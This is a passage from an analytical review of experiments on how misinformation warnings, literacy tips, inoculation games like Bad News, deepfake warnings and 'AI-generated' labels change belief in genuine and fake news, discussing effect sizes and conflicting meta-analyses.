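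van Erkel and colleagues also examined whether people applied the advice. Some participants saw a version of the false article that credited its claim to a respected public research institute, and others saw a version without any source. In the control group the missing source made no difference. People who had read the tips rated the article 0.24 points lower when the source was missing, so they had apparently learned to look for one. The tips did not lower belief in the false article when it named the institute, which suggests that a forger could defeat them with an invented citation. This use of sources was clear in Belgium but not in the Netherlands.

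The choice of true article limits what the experiment can show about genuine news. The pesticide story was neutrally written, cited its sources and had no language errors, so it passed the checks that the tips recommended. Readers who follow such tips might well reject an accurate story that names no source or contains spelling mistakes, just as the TrustedSec consultant's checks counted against a genuine bank alert. Both countries also have relatively high trust in the media and little political polarisation. Hoes and colleagues used claims about important political topics, and they found that belief in true claims fell in the United States and Poland.

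### Warnings about deepfakes

The largest loss of belief in a genuine item came from a warning about deepfakes. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) placed a written warning above a political video. The text began "WARNING: Computer scientists are increasingly concerned" about deepfakes, then explained that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. It did not claim that the video was fake.

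In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Some participants saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it, and half of each group saw the warning. Participants rated their agreement that the video was a deepfake on a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell real from fake.

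However, this experiment gave participants little chance to do better. The researchers made the deepfake by laying a computer-generated version of the actor's face over his own recording, so both videos had the same man, speech and setting. People who saw no warning could not tell them apart. When people can barely distinguish real videos from fake ones, a warning can hardly do anything except change their threshold for calling a video fake. The result shows what happens when people are warned about fakes they cannot recognise, which is probably common with good deepfakes.

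The second experiment used a real politician and only a real video. In the clip, from a 2002 debate, the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, the warning raised the share who agreed that the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%, and agreement rose by 0.26 points. When Ternovski and colleagues later asked whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, the share who correctly answered "true" was 14.1 percentage points lower among those who had seen the warning.

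Two features of these experiments probably made the effect larger than it would be for most news footage. The researchers chose the Romney clip because his position was unusual for a Republican, which gave viewers a reason to think it might be fake. They also put the warning directly above each video, so viewers could suppose it was there because of that video. Someone who sees a report about deepfakes on the evening news has no such reason to suspect a particular clip the next day. On the other hand, Ternovski and colleagues point out that people may meet far more alarming coverage in ordinary life than the few sentences in their experiment.

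A more specific warning can tell people how many fakes to expect. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in Britain five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine videos. Two other groups saw four genuine videos and a well-made deepfake, and the researchers told one of these groups beforehand that at least one of the five was a deepfake.

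Without a warning, people who had seen the deepfake were no more likely to report noticing anything out of the ordinary than people who had seen only genuine videos (32.9% versus 34.1%). In the warned group, 21.6% flagged only the deepfake. Everyone else in that group wrongly flagged at least one genuine video, and 45% of the whole group flagged more than one video.

Participants had to be right about all five videos to count as correct, so these figures understate how well they judged individual videos. Lewis and colleagues calculate that someone who judged each video correctly 65% of the time would get all five right 11.6% of the time. If every video were equally hard, a success rate of 21.6% would correspond to about 74% accuracy on each. Among people who flagged a single video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

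The experiment also does not establish how much the warning damaged belief in genuine videos. The researchers did not ask the unwarned groups which videos were deepfakes, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the warned group's. Lewis and colleagues describe their evidence of wider scepticism as suggestive. In the two unwarned groups, people who had already heard of deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something out of the ordinary, but they were not significantly more likely to do so when a deepfake was present. People who have heard of deepfakes may differ from others in many ways, so their knowledge of deepfakes may not be what made them more suspicious.

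Tips work better than bare warnings if they give people clues for telling real items from fakes. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five ways of teaching people to recognise AI-generated images, in an experiment with 1,200 American participants. Some read descriptions of common errors, such as missing fingers, impossible shadows and unreadable lettering. Others read the same descriptions with an example image for each. The remaining methods were a game in which people searched for the errors, practice with immediate feedback, and a short explanation of how image generators work. Participants then judged five real images and ten AI-generated ones.

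The control group recognised 61.3% of the AI-generated images. The written tips raised this to 68.8% and the illustrated tips to 74.3%, while the other three methods had no significant effect. The explanation of image generators taught people how fakes are made but not how they differ from photographs, so its failure fits the theory. It is harder to explain why practice with feedback failed, but ten images may have been too few to learn from.

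The control group correctly judged 84.0% of the real images, compared with 83.0% for people given the written tips and 80.0% for those given the illustrated ones. Geissler and colleagues tested whether such differences were negligible, which they had defined as less than five percentage points, and the result was inconclusive for every method. For the illustrated tips, the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. The test therefore does not establish that trust was maintained, although the paper concludes that the tips improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images".

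The illustrated tips made people better at telling real images from AI-generated ones (d′ rose from about 1.28 to 1.49) and readier to call any image fake (c fell from about 0.35 to 0.09). These signal detection measures are calculated from the group averages. If only the threshold had changed, people would have had to reject about 26% of the real images to reach the same hit rate, but they rejected 20%. The lower threshold therefore explains only part of the gain in detection. The tips will help only as long as image generators keep making the errors that the tips describe.

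### How large the effects are

The experiments use different scales, so the table below shows each change in belief as a percentage of the scale's range. For example, a fall of 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes 10%. The figures for Geissler and colleagues are changes in the percentage of images that people judged real. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Message | Belief in genuine items | Belief in fake items |
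|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and colleagues, United States | Six messages, significant effects only | −3.3 to −4.4 | −4.7 to −12.5 |
| Hoes and colleagues, Poland | Six messages, significant effects only | −4.3 to −5.3 | −7.0 to −9.7 |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | Warnings about misinformation | −0.5 to −1.2 (n.s.) | −0.8 to −1.5 (n.s.) |
| van Erkel and colleagues | "Fake news" tips | −0.8 (n.s.) | −4.7 |
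| van Erkel and colleagues | Mixed tips | +1.3 (n.s.) | −3.7 |
| Ternovski and colleagues, actor | Deepfake warning above the video | −12.2 | −8.3 |
| Ternovski and colleagues, Romney | Deepfake warning above the video | −4.3 | Not tested |
| Geissler and colleagues | Written tips | −1.0 (n.s.) | −7.5 |
| Geissler and colleagues | Illustrated tips | −4.0 (n.s.) | −13.0 |

The figures are not exactly comparable, because people use a four-point scale differently from a seven-point one. The two rows for Hoes and colleagues also leave out effects that were too small to reach significance, which makes the typical effect look larger than it was. Even so, most of the losses for genuine items are below about 5%. The exception is the recording of the unknown politician, who made an extreme proposal and about whom viewers had no other information.

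The content of the message explains some of the variation. Tips that point to checkable features, such as a missing source or a deformed hand, mostly lowered belief in fakes more than belief in genuine items. The usual news coverage of misinformation and the warning above the political videos contained no such clues, and they lowered belief in genuine items about as much as belief in fakes, or more. This fits the prediction that a bare warning mainly moves the threshold. The redesigned news coverage fits it less well, because in the United States it lowered belief in false claims about twice as much as belief in true ones. The tips on political bias do not fit the pattern either, since they gave people features to look for and still did only harm. Those features separate slanted news from balanced news, not true claims from false ones.

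### Later judgements, behaviour and realistic base rates

Both the benefits and the costs seem to fade quickly. When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. Geissler and colleagues repeated their test with new images two weeks later. People who had seen the illustrated tips still recognised 68.4% of the AI-generated images, against 63.5% in the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. A single warning is therefore unlikely to cause lasting distrust.

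But people hear warnings about scams, false news and deepfakes repeatedly, and these experiments do not show whether the effects build up or whether people stop paying attention. The control groups had also already heard such warnings for years, so the experiments measure the effect of one more warning. A small effect could mean either that warnings do little or that earlier warnings have already had most of their effect.

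Asking participants to rate a message's accuracy may hide part of a warning's effect. According to Levine, people normally do not consider whether a message is false, but rating its accuracy makes them do so. The control group would then also stop trusting by default, making the warning's effect look smaller than it is in ordinary reading. For this reason, *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* avoided asking whether headlines were real or fake, though it acknowledges that a question about credibility may still arouse suspicion. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, a third of the people who saw only genuine videos reported something out of the ordinary after a much more neutral question.

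Ratings also provide little evidence about behaviour. A participant who doubts a claim in a survey gives it a low rating, but at home the same person might look for a second report, ask a friend or forget the matter. Checking could correct much of the unwarranted doubt that these experiments record, while a reader who stops following the news would lose more than any rating shows. Geissler and colleagues asked whether participants would share each image on social media, but this measured only what people said they would do.

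Finally, most of the experiments contained far more fakes than people usually see. Two-thirds of the images in Geissler and colleagues' test were AI-generated, as were one in five of the videos that Lewis and colleagues showed their warned group, and half of Hameleers and van der Meer's statements were false. If the illustrated tips had exactly the effects that Geissler and colleagues measured, someone who looked at 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, would catch about 6 more fakes and reject about 38 more genuine images. The estimate for genuine images is uncertain, and people might become less suspicious again once they noticed how few fakes there were. But a rise of four percentage points in the share of genuine images rejected would be enough to produce six extra false alarms for every extra fake caught, and an experiment with about 185 people in each group can't reliably detect a change that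 small.

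## Experiments and pooled analyses of inoculation

Inoculation requires more of people than reading a list of tips. In some programmes they play at producing false news, and in others they watch videos about manipulation techniques. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in the 1960s that people who meet a weakened attack on a belief will resist a stronger attack later. His method protected one belief at a time. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed the online game *Bad News*, wanted a "broad-spectrum vaccine" that would work against false news on any subject by teaching the techniques behind it. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether such games teach people to recognise false news or only make them doubt all news.

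### What players do, and what the first tests measured

In *Bad News*, the player acts as a producer of fake news and tries to gain as many followers as possible without losing credibility (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*). The player makes choices, such as which of several false stories to share, and two meters show the effect on followers and credibility. If credibility falls to zero, the player loses. The player earns badges for six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19, works in much the same way but covers only fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

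Roozenbeek and van der Linden first tested *Bad News* in 2019 with a survey inside the game. More than 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same five news items, from 1 to 7, before and after playing. The researchers wrote the three false items, each based on one of the game's techniques, and took the two true ones from major world news. After the game, players rated the false items clearly less reliable (by at least 0.30 standard deviations) and the true ones almost the same (a difference of at most 0.04). The study had no control group, and everyone in the survey had chosen to take part.

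In 2020 Basol and colleagues added a control group that played Tetris. Participants rated 18 false tweets and 3 true ones, and those who had played *Bad News* lowered their ratings of the false tweets. Basol and colleagues concluded that the game makes people better at spotting misinformation techniques, but they did not report the ratings of the true tweets. Guay and colleagues later criticised judging such interventions by false items alone.

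In a supplement to another early test, Maertens and colleagues (2020) report that players' average rating of true news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 on the seven-point scale, or by about 7% of its range. They call this measure unreliable because it rests on so few items, and they point to a related study in which ratings of true news rose. Their caution is reasonable, but with so few true headlines, the test also can't establish that trust survived.

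### The 2023 reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained the raw data from five papers on the two games, including those by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, Basol and colleagues, and Maertens and colleagues. For each person, they calculated the area under the ROC curve, which measures discrimination, and a separate measure of leaning, from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false). The table compares players with control groups in four of the experiments. Each cell gives the average before and after the game.

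| Experiment | Discrimination, players | Discrimination, control | Leaning towards "false", players | Leaning towards "false", control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, Basol and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, Maertens and colleagues, first experiment | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, Maertens and colleagues, second experiment | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
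| *Go Viral!*, Basol and colleagues (2021) | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

The players became more inclined to call news false, and this tendency rose by 0.11 to 0.23 more than in the control groups. Their ability to tell true news from false hardly changed. The change was not statistically significant in the three *Bad News* experiments, and in the *Go Viral!* experiment the control group improved significantly too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people more distrustful in general without improving this ability.

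The same figures are also consistent with a very small improvement, though they count heavily against a large one. In all four experiments, the players' discrimination rose by 0.01 to 0.03 more than the control group's, equivalent to correctly picking the fake out of a pair one to three more times in a hundred. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reanalysis found a pooled gain over control groups with an effect size of 0.08.

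The in-game survey did show a significant gain, from 0.88 to 0.91, but its two true items were poorly suited to the test. Both concerned events that media worldwide had covered heavily, so many players must have known they were true. Players who recognise a real event will keep rating it as reliable even if the game has made them more suspicious. Added suspicion then lowers only their ratings of the invented items, which looks like better discrimination.

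The amount of suspicion the game adds also seems to depend on the headlines. In one of the reanalysed experiments, players who rated one set of headlines before and after the game rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on the measure of leaning. Players who rated another set rose from 0.14 to 0.17, a change that was not significant.

### Tests by other researchers

The best independent test came from psychology students in Canada. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes how four teams separately repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with updated tweets, 24 false and 8 true. Each team chose its own wording and scales. Together they had usable data from 353 students, about half of whom played *Bad News* while the rest played Tetris.

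All four teams found that *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets, as Basol and colleagues had reported. It lowered belief in true tweets almost as much, with effect sizes of 0.58 for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. Players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on this ability as if it had one. One team's results looked somewhat better for the game (0.64 for false tweets and 0.36 for true ones), but the difference was only just significant and the other three teams did not find it.

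Experiments that use Tetris as the control cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of seeing fake posts, because Tetris players see no news. People who spend 15 minutes reading invented stories may become warier of the next story, whatever the game teaches. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, recommend a control group that sees the same material in the same game format but gets no training in spotting fakes.

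Seabrooke and colleagues' own experiment followed up the most favourable result for *Bad News*, from a 2023 study by Iyengar and colleagues. That study tested 1,002 adults recruited through Indian universities and found a marked gain in discrimination between true and false headlines (effect size 0.45), which held up in a ROC analysis. But everyone rated one set of Indian headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Average discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The tendency to rate headlines as false rose from 0.05 to 0.09, which was not significant.

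This result makes a gain as large as 0.45 doubtful, but it does not explain where that gain came from. If the second set had been easier, people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved and the others should have got worse, but neither happened. Several explanations remain possible because the headlines had aged by the time of the new experiment and the participants came from an online panel instead of universities. Each person also rated only two true headlines at a time, and the new experiment had no control group either.

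Seabrooke and colleagues also discuss a test by Axelsson and colleagues (2024) with 516 Swedish school students, whose discrimination rose from 0.87 to 0.91. They treat this gain as negligible because its reported effect size was 0.06. That effect size is hard to reconcile with the gain, since a smaller rise in the 2019 survey, from 0.88 to 0.91, had an effect size of 0.17. The lack of a control group is a stronger reason for caution, because students may do better the second time they take a test.

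### Two pooled analyses with opposite conclusions

The game's developers and their colleagues answered the criticism with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more sceptical overall. They recommend using inoculation on a large scale.

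A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion in a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This method compares several measures with a control group and, through that group, with one another. Inoculation, media-literacy training and writing letters to older people all made people stricter without making them better at telling true from false.

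The preprint can show less about inoculation than its headline number of participants suggests. According to its supplement, the main comparison used 19,260 people, of whom only 729 had received inoculation. The table gives the main estimates with 95% credible intervals. In the last column, a positive number means people were more ready to judge news false.

| Measure | People | Change in discrimination (d′) | Shift towards "false" |
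|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media-literacy training | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Letters to older people | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Prompts to think about accuracy | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

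The two pooled analyses may conflict less on discrimination than their conclusions suggest. A gain of 0.02 in the area under the curve, about what players showed in the 2023 reanalysis, corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.1 in d′. The interval for inoculation includes a gain of that size. Nearly the whole interval for media-literacy training lies above zero, so "did not enhance discrimination" is too strong a conclusion for that training. A small real benefit could easily be statistically significant in a sample of 37,025 people but not in one of 729.

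The disagreement about distrust is harder to resolve this way. The network meta-analysis found a shift towards rating items as "false" even with its small inoculation group, and the 2023 reanalysis and the Canadian teams also found clear shifts. Simchon and colleagues, who had the most data on inoculation, found no such shift.

Tom Stafford, a psychologist who writes about the dispute, points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the research group's own work. If they share a flaw, such as fakes that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them does not remove it. Stafford says he knows of no such flaw, and he praises the open data and preregistration. The origin of the data also cannot fully explain the group's conclusion, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used experiments by the same group and came to the opposite conclusion.

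Stafford cites Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation increases scepticism without improving discrimination. But their experiments did not test inoculation, and the fact-checks they tested did improve discernment. The Canadian teams' work is much better evidence for his point.

The choice of items is a more promising explanation. Since one set of headlines produced a clear shift in leaning and another almost none, a different mix of headlines could change the pooled result. The two analyses also describe their categories differently, as "reliable" and "unreliable" news in Simchon and colleagues and as true and false news in the preprint. If an experiment counts a manipulative post as unreliable, participants can score well by recognising the technique they have just learned, even if the post contains no false statement. This could explain why inoculation looks better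 in one analysis than in the other, but it remains a guess until someone compares the results for each kind of item.

The calculations also differ. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates effects for individuals and experiments together. The network meta-analysis first calculated a d′ and a threshold for each person and then pooled them. These individual values are crude when someone has rated only two or three true headlines. On scales with an odd number of points, the network meta-analysis also treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded people with missing values. Across the data, it lost 27.68% of participants. People who choose the midpoint are unsure, and training might well affect them more than others. A check on data from scales without a midpoint included no inoculation group, so it cannot show whether the exclusions affected the inoculation results.

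The preprint's claim about lasting effects also calls for caution. According to its abstract, improvements in discrimination became evident after three to four weeks. In the supplement's model, however, the gain of 0.18 at four weeks is the estimate for the control group. The change for inoculated participants was 0.22 lower, so they had no gain over that period. Retaking the test probably explains the control group's improvement better than any training does.

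Further pooled analyses of inoculation add little on trust in genuine news. Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, included 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but only 26 measured the credibility of real information. They found better discernment on average, with an effect size of about 0.20. However, Seabrooke and colleagues note that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news in the studies this analysis shares with the 2023 reanalysis. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize the methods of an inoculation meta-analysis in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a preprint, is larger, with 85,373 participants, but its two outcomes are the credibility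 of misleading content and people's willingness to share it, so it provides no evidence on belief in genuine content.

### How much the added suspicion matters

The network meta-analysis found a modest shift from inoculation. Before their course, the trainees in the earlier example rejected 31% of genuine items and 69% of fakes. A shift of 0.10 would raise these shares to about 35% and 73%. If 50 of every 1,000 items were fake, the trainees would catch about two more fakes and reject about 36 more genuine items. For news, catching so few extra fakes does not justify rejecting that many genuine items, though it could for messages about money.

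People in these experiments also tend to be suspicious before any training. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effects from 194,438 participants who judged news stories. People generally told true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Measures that add suspicion therefore reinforce people's existing tendency to doubt true news.

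This finding seems to conflict with Levine's claim that people believe by default, but asking people to rate accuracy interrupts that default. These experiments, like those on warnings, also include an unusually high share of fakes. In the Canadian experiments, three-quarters of the tweets were false, and Graham and colleagues suggest that this may have justified the distrust students showed even before the game. The same students may well be more trusting when they read the news at home.

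### Manipulative news and false news

*Bad News* might lower trust in true stories because it teaches people to notice emotional language and polarisation, which accurate news also contains. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. Of these, 52% evoked negative feelings, 30% evoked positive ones, and 18% were neutral. Seabrooke and colleagues cite another study, which found that reputable newspapers covered the pandemic in a highly polarised way.

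False news contains more negative emotion on average, so the clue has some value. But a reader who treats negative emotion as a sign of falsehood will reject many accurate reports of deaths, wars and disasters. The tips on political bias that Hoes and colleagues tested may have failed for the same reason.

The players may still be right to suspect manipulation, because an accurate report can use frightening language to hold a reader's attention. Participants can express that suspicion when they rate how "reliable" or "manipulative" a headline is, but not when they are asked only whether it is true. A lower reliability rating for an emotional but accurate story is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a judgement that the story is false. The Canadian results are more worrying because the teams asked mainly about truth and accuracy and still found lower belief in true tweets.

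Another possible reason for the weak results is that *Bad News* concentrates on fake stories and teaches little about how to recognise a true one. It also teaches explicit rules, which people rarely use when they judge news. In an experiment with 327 Americans, participants told true headlines from false ones well above chance, but they reported relying on a describable rule only 6% of the time. More often they used intuition, familiarity or what they already knew. Nobody has shown that these habits explain why *Bad News* adds so little, but they suggest why a list of six techniques might not replace a reader's existing judgement.

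Inoculation with more specific content may do less damage to belief in true statements. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect size of 0.11), but not false statements in favour of climate action. For true statements of both kinds, equivalence tests indicated that any change was too small to matter, although the estimates leaned slightly towards worse judgements. These analyses were exploratory, but belief in true statements held up much better than it did in the Canadian experiments.

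### Practice with feedback

If people learn to notice features that genuine news also has, they may need practice on genuine news. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises to *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. In the exercises, players rate the reliability of several news items and find out whether they were right. Players who have become too suspicious learn that some of the stories they rejected were true.

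Across six experiments, players who did the exercises judged news better than players who had only the game. In the four experiments that built feedback into the games, most of the benefit came from better recognition of real news, whereas the original game mainly lowers belief.

Seabrooke and colleagues list effect sizes from ROC analyses of three of these experiments. In one, with 2,558 participants, playing *Bad News* without feedback made people more inclined to answer "false" (0.35) but did not significantly change their discrimination. With feedback, the shift towards "false" was less than half as large (0.16), and discrimination improved by only 0.06. In another, with 882 participants, the game with feedback improved discrimination by 0.19 and made people slightly less inclined to answer "false". The third, with 419 participants, found no change in either measure. Feedback seems to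 prevent general distrust better than it teaches people to recognise false news.

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues tested training that gave participants practice at judging headlines but no lesson in manipulation. In three experiments with 1,135 Americans, participants first saw headlines labelled true or false, then sorted further headlines themselves and found out after each one whether they had been right. After training on 64 headlines, they rated new ones from 1 (false with high confidence) to 6 (true with high confidence). The second experiment added badges for good scores, and the third also put the hardest headlines first so that participants would see their scores improve.

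The next table compares trained participants with the control group. Changes in belief are percentages of the scale's range, calculated from the statistical models in the paper. As before, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Discrimination, trained | Discrimination, control | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −6.2 | −1.0 (n.s.) |
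| 2 | 0.76 | 0.73 (difference n.s.) | −3.8 | +1.2 (n.s.) |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.74 | −8.8 | −3.0 |

Pooled across the experiments, the training improved discrimination by an effect size of 0.24 and increased the leaning towards "false" by 0.43. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues argue that this increased leaning, though it resembles the side effect of the games, mostly has a different cause. If training makes false stories less convincing without affecting how people judge true ones, people will call more stories false overall, which increases the measured leaning.

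Suppose the trainees in the earlier example catch 84% of fakes after a course instead of 69%, and still reject 31% of genuine items. They have become better at recognising fakes and doubt genuine items no more than before, yet c falls from 0 to −0.25, which indicates a leaning towards "fake". A change in c or a similar measure is therefore evidence of general distrust only if belief in genuine items has also fallen. The first two experiments fit this pattern of better recognition without added distrust well, but in the third, belief in true headlines fell significantly. The Canadian students came to doubt true tweets almost as much as false ones, so better recognition of fakes alone cannot explain the *Bad News* result there.

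A further experiment removed the labels and feedback, so participants sorted 62 headlines without learning which were true. They did not get better at telling true news from false, and afterwards they rated both as less believable. The experiment had no control group, but the result suggests that merely asking people to sort a mixture of true and false news can make them more distrustful. It also strengthens the case against comparing *Bad News* with Tetris.

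The benefit of practice did not last in the one follow-up, 31 days after the second experiment. Trained participants were no better than the control group at judging headlines or telling real websites from fake ones. The immediate effect in that experiment had been weak, so there was little benefit that could have lasted.

Practice seems to work much better when real and fake items look different. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an experiment in which similar training taught people to distinguish photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones, with an effect size of up to 1.82, against 0.30 at most for headlines. AI-generated faces tend to have unusually regular proportions, which people can learn to see from examples. A headline claiming that vaccines contain microchips has no such visible sign, and practice on other headlines does not teach a reader about vaccines. The amount of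 practice may also matter, since the feedback practice that failed in the study by Geissler and colleagues used only ten images.

People may struggle to tell true news from false partly because they don't try hard enough. In the network meta-analysis, financial incentives produced the clearest gain of any measure compared, improving discrimination by 0.20 without making people more suspicious. Paying people doesn't teach them what false news looks like, so these participants must already have had some ability they were not using.

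## Experiments with labels on single items

Unlike tips and games, a label applies to a single item, so it could in principle lower belief in fakes without lowering belief in genuine items. But readers may believe a labelled item less even when it is true. They may also take a missing label as a sign that an item is genuine, and believe it more than they would on a platform without labels. Experiments therefore have to measure the effects on labelled and unlabelled items separately, because a label that works well on the item that carries it can still mislead readers about other items.

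### What "AI-generated" does to a true headline

In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022), Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues showed 4,034 Americans real headlines, half of them true, and attributed each to a human reporter or an "AI reporter". In the first experiment, each person saw only one kind of attribution, and the AI attribution lowered accuracy ratings by 0.076 points on a scale from 1 to 4. In the second, each person saw both kinds, and the AI attribution lowered ratings by 0.145 points. The paper reports these drops as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, but they are about 2.5% and 5% of the scale's range. The AI attribution lowered ratings of true headlines almost as much as those of false ones in the first experiment, and just as much in the second.

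In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) compared several ways of applying labels. Their first experiment, with 1,976 Americans, used eight true stories from mainstream outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking sites. Each story had two headlines, the original and one that ChatGPT wrote from the article. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half rated their willingness to share them, both on scales from 1 to 6. The table combines the two ratings.

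| Group | Headlines that carried a label | Change in ratings of labelled headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – |
| Correct labels | All AI-written headlines ("AI-generated") | −0.17 |
| Missing labels | Half of the AI-written headlines | −0.14 |
| Noisy labels | Half of the AI-written and half of the human-written headlines | −0.20 (AI-written), −0.12 (human-written) |
| False labels | All false headlines ("false") | −0.56 |

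The figures for correct and false labels are comparisons with the control group. The other figures compare labelled and unlabelled headlines of the same kind within one group.

The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, whether a human or an AI had written them. This is general distrust, but only of the labelled items.

Correct labels lowered accuracy ratings by only 0.21 points, whereas true headlines in the control group scored 1.32 points higher for accuracy than false ones. A true headline with the label therefore remained much more credible than a false one without it. Readers who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

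Altay and Gilardi report that the label "AI-generated" had an average effect of 2.66 percentage points and the label "false" had one of 9.33. They divided each change by six, the number of points on the scale. Dividing by five, the distance from 1 to 6, gives 3.2% and 11.2%. Either way, "false" had more than three times the effect of "AI-generated", so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

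In this experiment, even the small penalty was a mistake, because AI-written headlines were true exactly as often as human-written ones. On a platform where AI-made posts are false more often than others, the same label would be weak evidence that a post was false, so it would be reasonable to believe it somewhat less.

### What readers think the label means

Altay and Gilardi looked for the reason in a second experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw "AI-generated" labels without any explanation. Three other groups each read a definition first. Under the mildest definition, a journalist wrote the article and AI polished the style. Under the middle one, AI wrote a first draft from sources that the journalist supplied. Under the strongest, AI chose the topic and wrote everything.

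Unexplained labels lowered ratings by 0.10 points, about as much as labels explained as meaning that AI had done all the work (0.08 points). Labels with either of the other two definitions had no significant effect. When Altay and Gilardi asked participants what the label meant, they agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article" (5.1 on a seven-point scale).

Besides correcting a wrong assumption, the two milder definitions may have reassured readers by telling them that a journalist had been involved. Altay and Gilardi called the assumption unrealistic because major news organisations then mostly used AI under supervision, but it could become more realistic if outlets hand more of the writing to AI.

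Longer explanations do not reliably help. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a study in which detailed disclosures about AI use, human oversight and accountability led news readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and their subscriptions. Participants had said they preferred the detail. In another study it cites, readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. Readers still trusted the outlet less than when it used photographs.

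People who disclose that they used AI can also be trusted less. According to LeeYouk, Schilke and Reimann found this in 13 experiments, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. Trust in a person can fall without any change in belief in a particular item. Conversely, Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in headlines but did not change trust in the news or in journalists. The loss of trust in people who disclose still matters for genuine content, because it gives honest users of AI a reason not to disclose it. If they don't, much harmless AI-made content will be unlabeled.

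### The science posts that gained and lost

An experiment in China produced a much more worrying result. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, had 433 people rate eight posts about food and health. GPT-4 wrote the posts, four accurate and four false, in the style of the social network Weibo. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice saying AI had generated them. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, or about 5% of its range, and raised the credibility of false ones. If this happened generally, labels would make people worse at telling true from false.

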